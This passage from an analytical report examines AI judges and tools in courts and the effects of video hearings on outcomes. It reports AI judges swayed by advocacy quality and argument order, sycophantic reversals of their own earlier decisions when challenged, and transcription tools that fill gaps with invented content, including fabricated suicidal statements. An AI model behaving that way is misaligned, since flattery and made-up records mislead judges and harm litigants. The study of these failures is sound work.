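Judges should neither be closed to argument nor simply side with whoever argues better. Suttle and Lillis tested where AI models fall between these extremes. They used 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They reasoned that when a court splits, the question is one on which competent lawyers disagree.

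Four language models of differing ability, acting as advocates, wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Twenty AI judges (various models, some tested at two reasoning settings) then read the facts, the legal issue and one argument per side, and chose a winner. They made about 24,000 decisions in all.

The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random. If an AI judge paid no attention to the quality of the advocacy, each advocate would therefore win about half the time, whatever the merits of the cases. For any two advocates, Suttle and Lillis measure the departure from an even split as

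p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n,

where m₁ and m₂ are the advocates' wins against each other and n is the number of contests between them. If one advocate wins 75% of the time, p is 0.25.

In Suttle and Lillis's study, all 20 AI judges favoured stronger advocates. Across all pairings, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 70% of the time. (The paper's text gives 71%, but the highest value in its results corresponds to 70%.) The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

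The table lists five of the AI judges. Its last two columns come from follow-up tests. In one test, the researchers swapped the order of the two sides. In the other, they had the model decide without any arguments, then gave it only an argument for the opposite result.

| AI judge | Stronger advocate wins, all pairings | Strongest advocate beats weakest | Result changes when order is swapped | Result changes after a one-sided argument |
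|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 61% | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61% | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-chat 3.1 | 69% | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 63% | 58% | 82% |

Swapping the order changed GPT-5-nano's answer more often than random guessing would have. It probably looks like the most independent judge in the first two columns because it could not distinguish good arguments from bad ones, which made it hard to persuade.

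Suttle and Lillis conclude that order changes the models' answers more often than their ordinary inconsistency would. This is convincing for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave its usual answer 97% of the time when it saw no arguments, but less convincing for Gemini, which did so 92% of the time. At that rate, Gemini would contradict itself in roughly 8% to 15% of repeated runs anyway, so a change in 11% of cases could be chance.

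Siding with the better argument is not necessarily a mistake, because these appeals had no agreed answer and a stronger advocate may raise a sound point that a weaker one missed. Legal substance also had some effect: GPT-4o, the weakest advocate, won somewhat more often when the researchers gave it a summary of the arguments from the real appeal. But the AI judges also seem to have responded to something that people did not value. They consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, while neither of the two law graduates who compared pairs of arguments ranked it last. The graduates are an unreliable standard, since they agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs.

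The study did not compare the models with humans. Suttle (2026) writes in *Judge Dread?*, an article for the Law Society of Ireland, that nobody knows whether the models are easier or harder to persuade than human judges, and that finding out would require experiments on judges.

A judge who relied on such a tool would inherit part of its preference for the better advocate. Suppose that in evenly balanced cases she would, on her own, side with each advocate equally often, while the AI recommends the stronger advocate's side 70% of the time. Suppose also that her view and the AI's are independent, and that she switches to the AI's recommendation in 19% of the cases where she would have disagreed, roughly the Dane County judge's rate with the PSA. The stronger advocate's success rate then becomes

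50% + 0.19 × (70% − 50%) = 53.8%.

In 1,000 such cases, 38 more would go to the party with the better advocate. If the judge always followed the AI, 200 more would. She could not detect this in any single case, because each recommendation would come with plausible legal reasons.

Choices unrelated to the merits, such as which side's submission someone pasted in first, would also affect her decision. The choice of model matters too. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes an experiment in which two AI models given the same arbitration file systematically reached different answers.

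Arguing with the model would not reliably protect her. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw its own earlier decision followed by an argument for the other side, it changed its answer in 55% of trials, compared with 11% when it saw the same kind of argument without its earlier decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with the user. Chief Justice Bell's worry about chatbots that back down when challenged is well founded for some models. However, GPT-5.1 changed its answer slightly less often when it saw its earlier decision.

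Suttle warns that an excessively persuadable model gives a structural advantage to parties who can afford the best advocates, human or AI. People without lawyers may be at a greater disadvantage than his experiment implies, because even its weakest advocate wrote a competent argument from a tidy set of facts. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) similarly criticizes the standard tests of legal AI for using clean inputs, unlike the papers that unrepresented people file. But an unrepresented person can now ask a strong model to write her submission, which might narrow the gap. A human judge can also narrow it at a hearing by asking her for information that a lawyer would have provided.

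### Trust that does not depend on real review

Losing parties seldom see how a judge used an AI tool, so their sense of having been heard depends largely on the procedure they can see. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia reported two experiments in which ordinary people considered proceedings before a machine less fair than those before a human. Human judges averaged 4.4 on a seven-point fairness scale and AI judges slightly under 4, according to Innovation Origins. But an AI-led proceeding with a hearing and an understandable decision was rated as fair as a human-led one with neither.

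Courts mostly propose that a human consult the machine and then decide. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement in two experiments with 7,651 participants. They evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. Adding the human reviewer removed the fairness gap, even when the review was minimal.

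Review closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, a Dutch law journal's seminar notice about an earlier version of the research, reports that the gap between human and robot courts was smaller among Black participants than among White ones. The two findings are compatible. Black participants may have less confidence in human judges and so be less reassured by human review, but this is a guess.

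If people rate a decision as equally fair after a thorough review and a brief one, a court could cut its review from an hour to a minute without losing public trust. Complaints and satisfaction surveys would not reveal the change, so public trust cannot serve as evidence that the review works. Chen and colleagues call this danger "human-washing", meaning that nominal oversight could make a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate.

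Suttle quotes the American Arbitration Association's chief technology officer as saying that the idea behind its AI arbitrator is "to let the AI lead", while the human's role is to review and validate the output. Parties might find this process fair whether the arbitrator reads the whole file or only the proposed award.

Judges sometimes speak of trust and real review as a single aim. Legal Tech Monitor's *In Opinion Footnote 5th Circuit Calls Out Trial Judges AI Use* (2026) reports that Judge Edith Jones, of the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, quoted Senator Grassley's view that AI must not replace legal judgement and that the public must not perceive judges as outsourcing theirs. Chen and colleagues' evidence suggests that a court could avoid that perception while still letting AI replace its judges' legal judgement.

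Participants in these experiments evaluated other people's cases, and a defendant who has just lost his liberty might care a great deal about how long the judge spent on his file. Sargeant's review also concludes that even limited use of AI to assist tribunals may reduce public perceptions of fairness and dignity, though attitudes may differ by country or by how researchers describe the tool. The review found no evaluation of whether human oversight was effective in a British system, although judicial guidance treats such oversight as the main safeguard.

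### Whether saved time returns to the parties

Supporters of AI can reply that overloaded adjudicators already give the parties little attention. *All rise for JudgeGPT*, by Feiner, reports that Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of the Michigan Supreme Court, used to review complaints that lower-court judges had failed to consider key evidence or to rule on part of a case. McCormack now works on an AI decision-maker, which would also make mistakes but would not run short of time for its cases. Her work gives her an interest in the argument, but a judge who reads an accurate summary may well respond better to the parties than one who only has time to skim the file.

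The reply is strongest if judges spend the time AI saves on the parties. Suppose a judge works 40 hours a week on 20 cases, or two hours a case, and a tool saves her half an hour on each. She could spend the extra ten hours questioning witnesses and reading exhibits. Or the court could give her six more cases, leaving about an hour and a half per case. Both would look like the same gain in efficiency. The gain reported in Pakistan was in the number of cases resolved, which doesn't measure how much attention each party received.

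Shorter delays are also valuable, but they are a gain in speed, and a court that cites them to justify AI assistance should not also claim that its judges now listen more.

Almost nobody has measured how people use the time that AI tools save them. Sargeant identified 45 AI tools in use or development across British administrative, civil and family justice, and only a small minority had a publicly available evaluation. These evaluations relied on users' own estimates of the time they saved. None examined the effects on people whose cases were sorted, advised on or decided with the help of AI.

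A court could test whether AI assistance makes decisions less responsive to the parties by giving the tool to randomly chosen judges and keeping the caseload fixed for half of them. It would compare both groups with judges who did not have the tool, recording how long hearings lasted and how much of each file the judge opened. Reviewers who had the full file but did not know which judges had used AI would then list the arguments and evidence each party relied on and check whether the decision addressed them.

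Reviewers should not count an argument as answered just because the decision mentions it, since a language model can easily write a polite sentence about every argument. They would have to check whether the reasons address the argument, and report the results separately for people without lawyers. If judges with the tool and a fixed caseload answered no more of the parties' points than judges without it, the time saved would not have gone to the parties' arguments.

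## What video hearings do to judgement and outcomes

Video might weaken an adjudicator's attention to the parties even when nobody uses AI. Several studies have found worse outcomes for people who appear by video. In most of these studies, though, those people also had other disadvantages, such as bad equipment, little contact with a lawyer, or detention far from the court.

### Two million remote immigration hearings

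US immigration courts, which decide whether people must leave the country, have used video since the 1990s. *Immigration Courts* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), counts nearly 6 million hearings in fiscal years 2022 to 2025. About 2.2 million of them (37%) were remote, meaning that the judge, the person facing removal or both took part from outside the courtroom. According to GAO, remote hearings rose by almost 50% over the period, but in-person hearings rose much faster, so the remote share fell to almost a third by fiscal year 2025.

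Detained people appeared remotely in about 73% of their 731,000 hearings, compared with about a third for everyone else. A simple comparison of remote and in-person outcomes would therefore partly compare detained people with people who were not detained. GAO's figures are also based only on where the judge and the person facing removal were, so an "in-person" hearing may have had a lawyer or interpreter attending by video.

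GAO interviewed judges and government lawyers from four courts, along with members of a judges' association and an association of immigration lawyers. Their views of video hearings were mostly favourable. A judge in Minnesota, whose court also covers North and South Dakota, said video spared people long journeys in bad weather. Another judge could group people by language and explain their rights to each group at once. Lawyers could take clients in other states, and government lawyers could appear in several courts on the same day.

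The complaints were about judges' differing preferences, interpretation and, less often, technology. Some judges almost never allow video, and some find it easier to assess credibility in person. One said it was hard to be sure a witness on video was not reading from notes. GAO staff watched a judge pause a hearing over this suspicion until the witness used the camera to show there was no paper.

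Interpretation may be the more serious problem, because about 2 million of the 2.2 million remote hearings involved people who did not speak English. In a courtroom, an interpreter can speak continuously into a person's headphones. The courts' video system does not allow this, so everyone has to pause after each statement. Officials and some of the judges and lawyers said this could make a hearing take two or three times as long, which offsets some of the time video saves.

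GAO also observed 22 hearings and saw no technical problems in 15 and minor ones in seven. The sample was small, and GAO does not treat it as representative. GAO did not interview the people facing removal or compare the outcomes of remote and in-person hearings. Its report is good evidence that court professionals find video convenient, but it cannot show whether video changes their decisions.

### Bail by closed-circuit television

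The largest measured effect comes from Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. On 1 June 1999 the county moved most felony bail hearings to closed-circuit television. The defendant sat in a basement room near the holding cells while the judge and lawyers were in the courtroom. Diamond, Bowman and colleagues (2010), in *Efficiency and Cost*, analysed 645,117 bail decisions from 1991 to 2007 to measure the change in bail amounts.

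The researchers calculated the average bail for each month, adjusted it for inflation and estimated the trend before video hearings began in June 1999. They then measured how far the average jumped when the change took effect. Homicide and serious sexual assault cases kept live hearings, so they served as a control group. If something else had made judges stricter that month, bail should have jumped in those cases too.

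| Cases | Change in average bail when video began |
|---|---|
| All offences that moved to video | +51% |
| Six felonies analysed separately | +58% (armed robbery) to +90% (residential burglary) |
| Offences that kept live hearings | +13%, not statistically significant |

Armed robbery had the smallest increase of the six offences analysed separately, at 58% in the individual results, although the paper gives the range as 54% to 90%. The overall increase of 51% is lower than all six, presumably because it includes other offences, such as drug crimes, that the researchers could not identify reliably enough to analyse separately. The 51% is also slightly uncertain. It corresponds to a rise of $20,958, but the paper's model puts the average just before the change at about $33,084, which would make the rise 63%.

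The control group is small, at under 3% of felony cases, and its standard error means the true change for those offences could have been anything from a fall of about 5% to a rise of about 31%. Even a 31% rise is well below 51%, so a general turn towards strictness probably does not explain the whole jump. The rise also lasted, as average bail had been falling by about 0.66% a month before video and barely fell afterwards.

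It is much less clear that seeing a defendant on a screen made judges harsher. The black-and-white picture sometimes flickered, and its poor contrast made dark-skinned defendants particularly hard to see. To watch the judge, a defendant had to look at a monitor instead of the camera, which could make him seem to be avoiding eye contact. The lawyers in the courtroom could not see him on a monitor.

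Defendants also had very little help from a lawyer. An investigator from the public defender's office spent a few seconds with each defendant at the holding pen and wrote basic facts on a chart. A public defender who had never met the person then read those facts out in court. Hearings averaged about 30 seconds, and the court heard 100 to 150 cases a day.

Some of this haste probably arose because the county had moved bail hearings in late 1998 from local branch courts, where a public defender handled a dozen or more cases a day, to one central court. Average bail jumped when video began some months later, so centralisation alone does not explain the increase well. But a judge with 30 seconds and no useful information from the defence may rely more on what she can see, so a bad picture could do more damage than in a longer hearing.

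Diamond and colleagues describe an experiment by Colbert, Paternoster and Bushway on the effect of having a lawyer at a bail review. All the defendants appeared by video, but a randomly chosen group had lawyers in the courtroom. Those defendants were more likely to get lower bail or release without having to pay. The difference could have come from the lawyers' advocacy or from the information they had time to gather beforehand, but not from video, since both groups appeared that way.

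Diamond's team says it cannot tell which feature of the Cook County system raised bail. One member, Locke Bowman, had an interest in the result because he had brought the lawsuit against that system, and the data came from a subpoena in the case. However, the jump in bail is large and the method is easy to follow. A matching fall after the county returned to live hearings in December 2008 would have been useful evidence, but the data end a year earlier.

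The study also measured bail amounts, not whether the decisions were right. It covered only felonies and did not examine other conditions of release, as UNC Criminal Justice Innovation Lab's *Impact of Remote Bail Proceedings on Bail Decisions* notes. It therefore offers little guidance on a minor case heard today with clear video and a lawyer who has spoken to the defendant.

### Asylum and removal by video

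Walsh and Walsh compared asylum decisions from 2004 and 2005. Diamond and colleagues report that people who appeared in person were nearly twice as likely to receive asylum as those who appeared by video. However, most hearings were in person, and it was unclear how the courts chose cases for video.

Detention could explain much of this gap. Immigration courts at first used video mainly for people in detention, who may find it harder to hire a lawyer or collect documents. A comparison that does not separate the effects of detention from those of video would show worse results for video even if judges treated everyone the same.

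Eagly (2015), in *Remote Adjudication in Immigration*, dealt with this problem by studying only people detained throughout their cases. Her national sample had 153,835 removal cases from fiscal years 2011 and 2012, about a quarter of them heard by video. She also analysed 59,525 cases from eight courts that had each decided at least 1,000 cases by video and 1,000 in person.

In these courts, a person can ask for relief, which is permission to stay, such as asylum. Someone who does not expect to win may instead ask for voluntary departure, which means leaving without some of the legal penalties of a removal order.

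| | National, in person | National, video | Eight courts, in person | Eight courts, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had a lawyer | 18% | 15% | 16% | 11% |
| Applied for relief | 10% | 7% | 8% | 5% |
| Asked only for voluntary departure | 25% | 24% | 25% | 19% |
| Won relief, among those who applied | 40% | 40% | 44% | 39% |
| Ordered removed | 80% | 83% | 83% | 88% |

People on video were more likely to receive a removal order, but judges did not clearly treat their applications more harshly. Nationally, their applications succeeded at the same rate as those heard in person. In the eight courts, the five-point gap in success rates was no longer statistically significant once Eagly controlled for the judge, nationality, the type of charge, the year and whether the person had a lawyer.

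The larger difference was in how many people applied for relief. Using similar controls in the eight courts, Eagly estimated that 8.6% of people with in-person hearings would apply, compared with 4.5% of people with video hearings. If judges granted 40% of applications in both groups, about 34 of every 1,000 people would win relief in person and 18 by video. Video could therefore nearly halve the number of people allowed to stay, even if it didn't change how judges decide applications.

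Judges could also have treated video applications somewhat more harshly even though success rates were equal. If the people who gave up had weak claims, the remaining video applications would be stronger on average and should have succeeded more often than the in-person ones if judges treated both alike. Eagly raises this possibility, and her controls may not capture the strength of a claim.

The study also does not prove that video discouraged people from applying. The use of video usually depended on where the detention centre was and whether the courtroom had the equipment, not on how strong the case was. But a centre far from the court may also be far from lawyers and relatives. Fewer people held there might have had lawyers or made claims even if they had attended every hearing in person.

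Eagly's interviews support the idea that video affected the parties more than it affected the judges' rulings. Some lawyers said they hated it and that it dehumanised their clients, but most could not name a case they had lost because of it. Lawyers and judges described decisions that depended more on legal questions, documents and the content of testimony than on how a person looked. Detainees, however, could find the process confusing or illegitimate. A representative of the judges' association said detainees saw the judge as "a big, disembodied head on the television".

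Thorley and Mitts (2019) later repeated Eagly's work in *Trial by Skype*, with a closer focus on cause and effect. Bradley and Farber (2022), in *Virtually Incredible*, cite both studies as finding that detained people who appear by video are more likely to face deportation overall. Eagly also cites research on Social Security disability hearings in which some judges approved fewer claims by video and others approved more.

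### Courts that moved online in 2020

The pandemic moved many hearings online at once. Sometimes the judge and lawyers appeared on screens as well as the defendant, whereas in the Cook County system only the defendant was outside the courtroom. The pandemic also changed much else about the courts, so before-and-after comparisons from 2020 need particular care.

The Public Policy Institute of California's *Pandemic Policymaking and Changed Outcomes in Criminal Courts* drew on differences in when and how county courts adopted remote hearing policies. Overall conviction rates fell under these policies. Misdemeanour convictions fell most for Black people, and felony convictions fell most for white people.

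The fall in convictions may partly reflect delay, so it doesn't necessarily contradict Cook County's result. PPIC looked at outcomes within six months of arrest, and about 55,000 cases that would normally have finished in that time were still open at the end of 2020. A case that ended in a conviction in the seventh month would have been counted as one without a conviction. The research also measured the effect of having a remote hearing policy, not of appearing by video, since in some counties people had to ask for a remote hearing. The fall in convictions is therefore weak evidence of how judges respond to people who appear by video.

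In 2020, traffic courts at three courthouses in Pulaski County, Arkansas, were less likely to dismiss charges when the hearing took place by video. A difference-in-differences analysis, which compares changes over time between groups, found that this disadvantage was smaller when all litigants used the same technology. This suggests that unequal equipment caused at least part of the disadvantage. Someone with a weak phone signal may explain a speeding ticket badly, and a court could help by lending her a better device.

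### Who gets to court, and who drops out

One of video's main benefits is that it lets some people attend who otherwise would not. Outcome studies can miss this because they usually start with people who had a hearing. In The Indiana Lawyer's *The verdict on Zoom*, Judge Melissa May of the Court of Appeals of Indiana said that many rural people cannot afford to lose a day's work for a 20- or 30-minute hearing. Judge Miskel, who sits in a state court, said in Law360's *Judges Say Zoom Makes Courts Safer, Expands Due Process* that she had seen more disabled and vulnerable people attend since she began using Zoom.

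Safety is part of the appeal of video hearings. A person who fears the other party does not have to share a waiting room with them, and a judge can remove someone disruptive with a click. One immigration judge told GAO that in a courtroom she might have to stop and wait for a bailiff. But a judge could just as easily remove someone carelessly, for example because their microphone is faulty.

Video may now help with the shortage of lawyers that Eagly found among detained people. CAIR Coalition (2023), which represents immigrants in detention, says that lawyers once had to travel for a five-minute preliminary hearing or drive five hours to see a client. It says that working remotely lets them take on more clients and keep a client whom the authorities move to a distant centre. CAIR Coalition is an advocacy group, and its account does not compare outcomes. The arrangement it describes differs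 from Cook County's, where video separated defendants from lawyers they had barely met.

Litigants may prefer video hearings. *Accessing Justice with Zoom* (2023), a study led by Indiana University law professor Victor Quintanilla, surveyed people with cases in Indiana's civil courts. According to InkFreeNews' *Hoosiers Gave 'Zoom Court' High Marks*, the study covered 58 judges in 40 courts and received roughly 2,000 responses, about 30% of them from people with remote hearings. The researchers had expected people to prefer the courtroom, but respondents preferred video and were more satisfied with their outcomes. The Indiana Citizen reports that those who attended remotely were also less stressed.

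These results suggest that video does not always make people feel unheard. They do not show that the decisions were better, and the two groups may have had different kinds of cases. People who did not answer the survey, or who never managed to join their hearing, might also have given less positive answers.

People who miss a video hearing can lose their case or face arrest. Legal Aid DC's *Outcomes of Remote Hearings Must Be Studied by Courts* describes a Texas court that ruled against five tenants in one day because they had not logged in. Another Texas court issued an arrest warrant for someone who had missed a Zoom hearing. To know whether video improves access, a court would have to count everyone who should have attended, including those who lost by default, for both video and in-person hearings, because judges' impressions of who appears on screen leave out the people who never log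 in.

### How a screen could change a judgement

Poor sound is one of the better-tested explanations. In experiments that Bild and colleagues published in 2021, people who heard testimony in low-quality audio rated the witness less favourably and gave the evidence less weight. The participants were not judges deciding real cases, but the result is worrying because sound quality has nothing to do with whether a witness is telling the truth. A judge may also fail to notice the effect. She can ask a witness to repeat a word she missed, but if slightly muffled speech makes him seem unsure of himself, she has no obvious reason to stop the hearing.

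The video image can also affect how people judge a witness. Diamond and colleagues cite studies in which mock jurors rated children who testified in person as more honest, accurate and intelligent than those who testified by closed-circuit television. They also cite research showing that a change in camera focus can affect whether people, including professionals, think a suspect confessed voluntarily, so part of the effect of video may depend on camera placement.

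These experiments show that the medium can change whether people believe a witness, but not which medium leads to more accurate judgements. If mock jurors trust a child more when the child testifies in person, that helps mistaken children as well as truthful ones. A court would need to know whether people were better at telling true testimony from false, and average ratings of honesty cannot show that.

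Another possible explanation is that people may feel less empathy for someone they meet only on a screen, and some have read the bail and immigration studies as evidence of this. Bandes and Feigenson (2022) reviewed studies from before and after the pandemic began to see whether virtual courts reduce empathy. In *Empathy and Remote Legal Proceedings*, they note that the idea fits with research on physical distance.

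Neither the Cook County study nor Eagly's measured judges' empathy, and both results have other plausible causes. The later GAO interviews and Indiana survey did not measure it either. None of this is firm evidence that video by itself makes an adjudicator less empathetic. An experiment could test this by showing judges the same person live or on a good screen, with the same lawyer and information, and measuring the judges' empathy and decisions.

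Running the video call might also distract the judge. May said it was unfair to expect one person to both find the facts and manage Zoom, and that courts need trained staff for the technology. In the immigration courts, judges admit people from the waiting room, check cameras and deal with bad sound while following the testimony. This problem seems fairly easy to fix, because a clerk could do most of these tasks.

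Fatigue is also a plausible explanation, particularly when interpretation doubles or triples the length of a hearing. But none of these outcome studies measured how tired the judges were or compared decisions made early and late in a day of video hearings. Fatigue might also affect judges' decisions just as much in a courtroom.

### Demeanour as a guide to truthfulness

If, as Lord Sumption argues, a judge's impressions are part of judging, then not seeing a witness clearly is a real loss. The loss matters most in asylum cases, because people who flee persecution often cannot bring documents or witnesses. The judge may have to decide on testimony alone, and US law allows her to consider the applicant's demeanour, which includes facial expressions, tone of voice, gestures and hesitation.

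Bradley and Farber argue that demeanour is an unreliable guide to truthfulness even in person. An applicant's culture affects how she behaves towards an official, trauma can affect how she tells her story, and the judge hears her through an interpreter. A judge may mistake the effects of any of these, such as a flat voice or a long pause, for signs of lying.

Video adds new ways for a judge to misread an applicant. An applicant who looks at the judge's face on the screen appears to be looking away, because the camera is elsewhere. A delay on the line can sound like hesitation, and a tight camera shot hides her hands. The judge may then treat an effect of the equipment as evidence about the applicant.

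An appeal is unlikely to correct this. Appeal bodies defer to the trial judge on credibility because she saw the witness and they have only the written record. Bradley and Farber think this deference makes little sense when the judge saw a distorted image, and they would bar judges from disbelieving an applicant because of demeanour in a video hearing.

If demeanour is such poor evidence, losing some of it might improve decisions, provided the judge pays more attention to what the witness says. One immigration judge told Eagly that video makes no difference to a judge who concentrates on the content of testimony. But a judge who still looks for signs of lying on a screen is relying on the same poor evidence and seeing it less clearly. The judge would see the applicant better in the courtroom, but her expression still would not be a reliable sign of whether she is telling the truth.

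## How AI tools and remote hearings may act together

An adjudicator who meets the parties only on a screen may rely more on an AI system's account of them. If so, the combined harm of video hearings and AI summaries would be greater than the sum of their separate harms, which statisticians call an interaction.

No published study appears to have varied both the hearing format and the AI assistance, so nobody knows whether they interact. A related study, *Lost in Transcription* (Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman, 2026), had 207 American crowdworkers watch speakers with various accents give a talk, with subtitles that were either accurate or full of errors. Faulty subtitles lowered viewers' ratings of both the speaker and the talk. But everyone watched on a screen, so the study did not compare remote with in-person viewing, and rating a talk is very different from deciding a case.

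The rest of the evidence is indirect. Video hearings might make an adjudicator rely more on AI by putting errors into the record, weakening her impression of a witness, cutting her off from colleagues or leaving her less time to check its output.

### Errors in the transcript

A remote hearing already runs through software, so a court can easily record it and have AI transcribe, translate and summarise what people said. A mistake at any of these steps can carry over into the next.

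Ireland's Courts Service tested a transcription system on recordings from courthouses around the country. TheStory.ie's *Courts Service tested €170,000 AI transcription system* (2026) reports that a manual check of more than 30,000 words found 585 errors. The Courts Service put the word error rate at 2.2%, although 585 errors in 30,000 words is just under 2%. It said poor audio caused far more trouble than regional accents.

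A word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. At a rate of 2.2%, the transcript of a five-hour sitting at 130 words a minute would contain about 850 errors. Speechmatics, which sells speech recognition, says suppliers of Crown Court transcripts in the UK must reach 99.5% accuracy, which would allow fewer than 200. In April 2026 the Ministry of Justice announced, in *AI court transcripts to boost access to justice for victims*, a study of whether its own tool could meet the required standard.

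The Irish system is meant to help judges and staff find passages in a recording, so errors matter less than they would in an official transcript. The Courts Service tells users to check the system's output against the audio, but a busy judge might quote a passage without doing so.

Some errors matter much more than others. If the defendant in the fraud case says "I did not know the money was stolen" and the software drops "not", one error among thousands of words reverses the meaning. Names and technical terms are a particular problem. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026) tested twelve specialist fields and found that error rates on such terms were generally higher than the overall rates.

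Saadany, Orăsan and colleagues (2025), in *Employing AI for Better Access to Justice*, found the same problem in recordings of the UK Supreme Court, where a commercial system consistently transcribed the legal term "inherent vice" as "in your advice". Customising the system with legal texts and 139 hours of corrected transcripts made it 9% more accurate than generic ones. Giving a system hints seems to help less. Piskala (2025), in *PROFASR-BENCH*, gave speech models information about the subject and the speaker, and the average error rate barely changed, even when the hint contained the correct transcript.

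The evidence on accents is mixed. Researchers at the University of York found that automatic transcripts of police interviews had more errors, and more problematic ones, when the speakers had non-standard accents. This may not contradict the Irish result, because the effects of accent and sound quality are hard to separate. In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), 25 recorded messages in a mostly South Asian accent had about the same error rate as the others, but 16 of them also had a fan running in the background.

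Software also has to identify who is speaking. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) puts the error rate at 10–20% in spontaneous conversation where people talk over one another. Video hearings could reduce these errors, because each participant usually has a separate microphone, or increase them if people interrupt each other more.

Errors are harder to spot when a language model fills gaps in a transcript. *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, 2026) reports a warning from Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE that some tools used by social workers infer missing words when the audio is poor or contains long silences. Lefley cites Ada Lovelace Institute research that found an AI summary recording suicidal thoughts the person had never expressed. Some tools also delete the audio within 30 days, so a parent who disputes the record in the family court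 may have no way to prove it wrong, and it becomes easier for a parent to deny something they did say.

This can happen after an in-person hearing too, since courtrooms also have microphones. Video increases the risk mainly when the sound is worse. Poor audio, which made witnesses seem less credible in Bild's experiments, can also corrupt the transcript. A judge might then find that her poor impression of the witness matches an equally poor summary and take the match as confirmation.

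### Machine interpretation

Interpreting is harder for AI because the system has to recognise the words and then translate them. Braun and Singureanu (2026), in *AI, technology and the spoken word*, tested a system on a scripted hearing in English and Romanian in a moot court. They deducted one point for a serious error, half a point for a standard one and a quarter for a minor one. In simultaneous interpreting, the system translates while the person is still talking, and in consecutive interpreting it waits for a pause.

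| Points lost per 100 words | All errors | Wrong content | Missing content |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Romanian, simultaneous | 6.37 | 4.19 | 0.18 |
| English to Romanian, consecutive | 8.86 | 2.86 | 3.77 |
| Romanian to English, consecutive | 12.38 | 3.54 | 7.55 |

When a Romanian witness answers questions in an English court, the judge hears an English translation. Translation from Romanian into English had the worst score, and missing content made up about three-fifths of that score. The judge could miss part of the testimony and not know to ask about it.

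Errors in relaying questions to a witness can also make the witness look bad. The system turned "What did the officer say or do when you woke up?" into "When did you wake up?" A witness who replied "at seven" would seem to be avoiding the question, and an AI summary might record that she never answered it.

Automatic quality scores can miss such problems. "You may read it" became "Maybe you read it", yet COMET, a widely used measure, gave the translation 92, above its average for any part of the test. A court that chose a system based on such scores could badly overestimate the system's accuracy.

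Professional conference interpreters scored about 98% on the same kind of scale in an earlier study, compared with 88% to 94% for the machine. The studies used different speeches, and the moot court covered only one language pair, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Braun and Singureanu also describe a World Health Organization test, published in 2025, that used speeches in six languages. The average score was 46%, ranging from 36% for French to 51% for English, and only one of 90 segments reached the 75% pass mark. Newer systems may well do better.

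The American Translators Association's *Think AI should replace interpreters* reports that the National Center for State Courts, which supports American state courts, advises against replacing human interpreters with AI in live proceedings. The association represents translators and interpreters, so it has an interest in the question. Slator's *Proposed Wisconsin Bill Could See Courts Introduce AI Interpreting and Translation* describes a proposal to let courts use AI interpreting at their discretion, even in criminal cases.

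### Weaker impressions of a witness

A judge who finds a witness hard to read on video might give more weight to other sources, including an AI summary. It is reasonable to rely less on a source that has become less informative, but giving the summary more weight is a mistake if it is less reliable than she thinks.

The Psychology Research Evidence (PRE) Project's *Virtual Hearings Circle* (2025) offers some support for the idea that video weakens impressions. It reports a one-day discussion of Canada's remote refugee hearings among twelve people, including former refugee claimants, lawyers and academics. They worried that decision-makers would find it harder to see when a claimant was tired, distressed or trying to speak. If a judge misses these signals, the claimant may lose the chance to correct a mistake in the AI's account. But the project deliberately looked only for risks, so it cannot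 show how common these problems are or whether the benefits of video outweigh them.

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, describes a survey of six immigration courts. In three of them, judges identified cases in which they had changed their view of someone's credibility at an in-person hearing held after a video hearing. The switch from video may have caused the change, but the later hearing also gave the judges more time with the person and perhaps more evidence.

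Nobody seems to have measured whether judges turn to an AI summary when a remote hearing makes demeanour harder to assess. They might instead rely more on the documents or the lawyers' arguments, which could improve their decisions because demeanour is a poor guide to truthfulness.

A summary could also affect how a judge interprets what she sees. In the earlier asylum example, the summary gave the wrong departure date. If the judge asks about the date at a video hearing and the connection delays the applicant's answer by two seconds, she may mistake the delay for evasion because she has read that the dates conflict. She would be less likely to make that mistake in a courtroom, where there would be no connection delay, or with an accurate summary. This is only a hypothesis about how the two could interact.

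### Working alone and short of time

Remote work may also change whom an adjudicator asks for help. Ian Mackenzie, who has served on several Canadian tribunals, remembers regular coffee meetings and open office doors. In *AI and the further erosion of collegiality* (2025), he says that since the pandemic people have been less willing to phone a colleague than they once were to stop by an office. He worries that new adjudicators will take a "dumb question" to an AI assistant instead.

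A colleague might notice that the question is wrong, whereas some chatbots tend to agree with the user. But Mackenzie is describing his own experience rather than a study, and having a second crew member was no safeguard in Skitka's flight experiment. The problem also depends on where the adjudicator works rather than where the parties are. A judge can hold a video hearing from an office full of colleagues, or hear a case in court and write the decision alone at home.

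Finally, courts might use the time saved by video and AI to list more cases. Legal Futures' *Introducing AI “should be next phase of tribunal reform”* describes an Administrative Justice Council report that recommends a long-term video platform for British tribunals and proposes using AI to review evidence and schedule hearings. The council says AI should assist human judgement and not replace it.

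Immigration judges are already under pressure. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports a backlog of 104,400 asylum appeals and a two-week limit for decisions after a hearing. Judges may use a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot to summarise the evidence, list the disputed issues and fill in decision templates, but not to analyse the case. Lord Justice Dingemans, who heads the tribunals, says judges arrive better prepared as a result.

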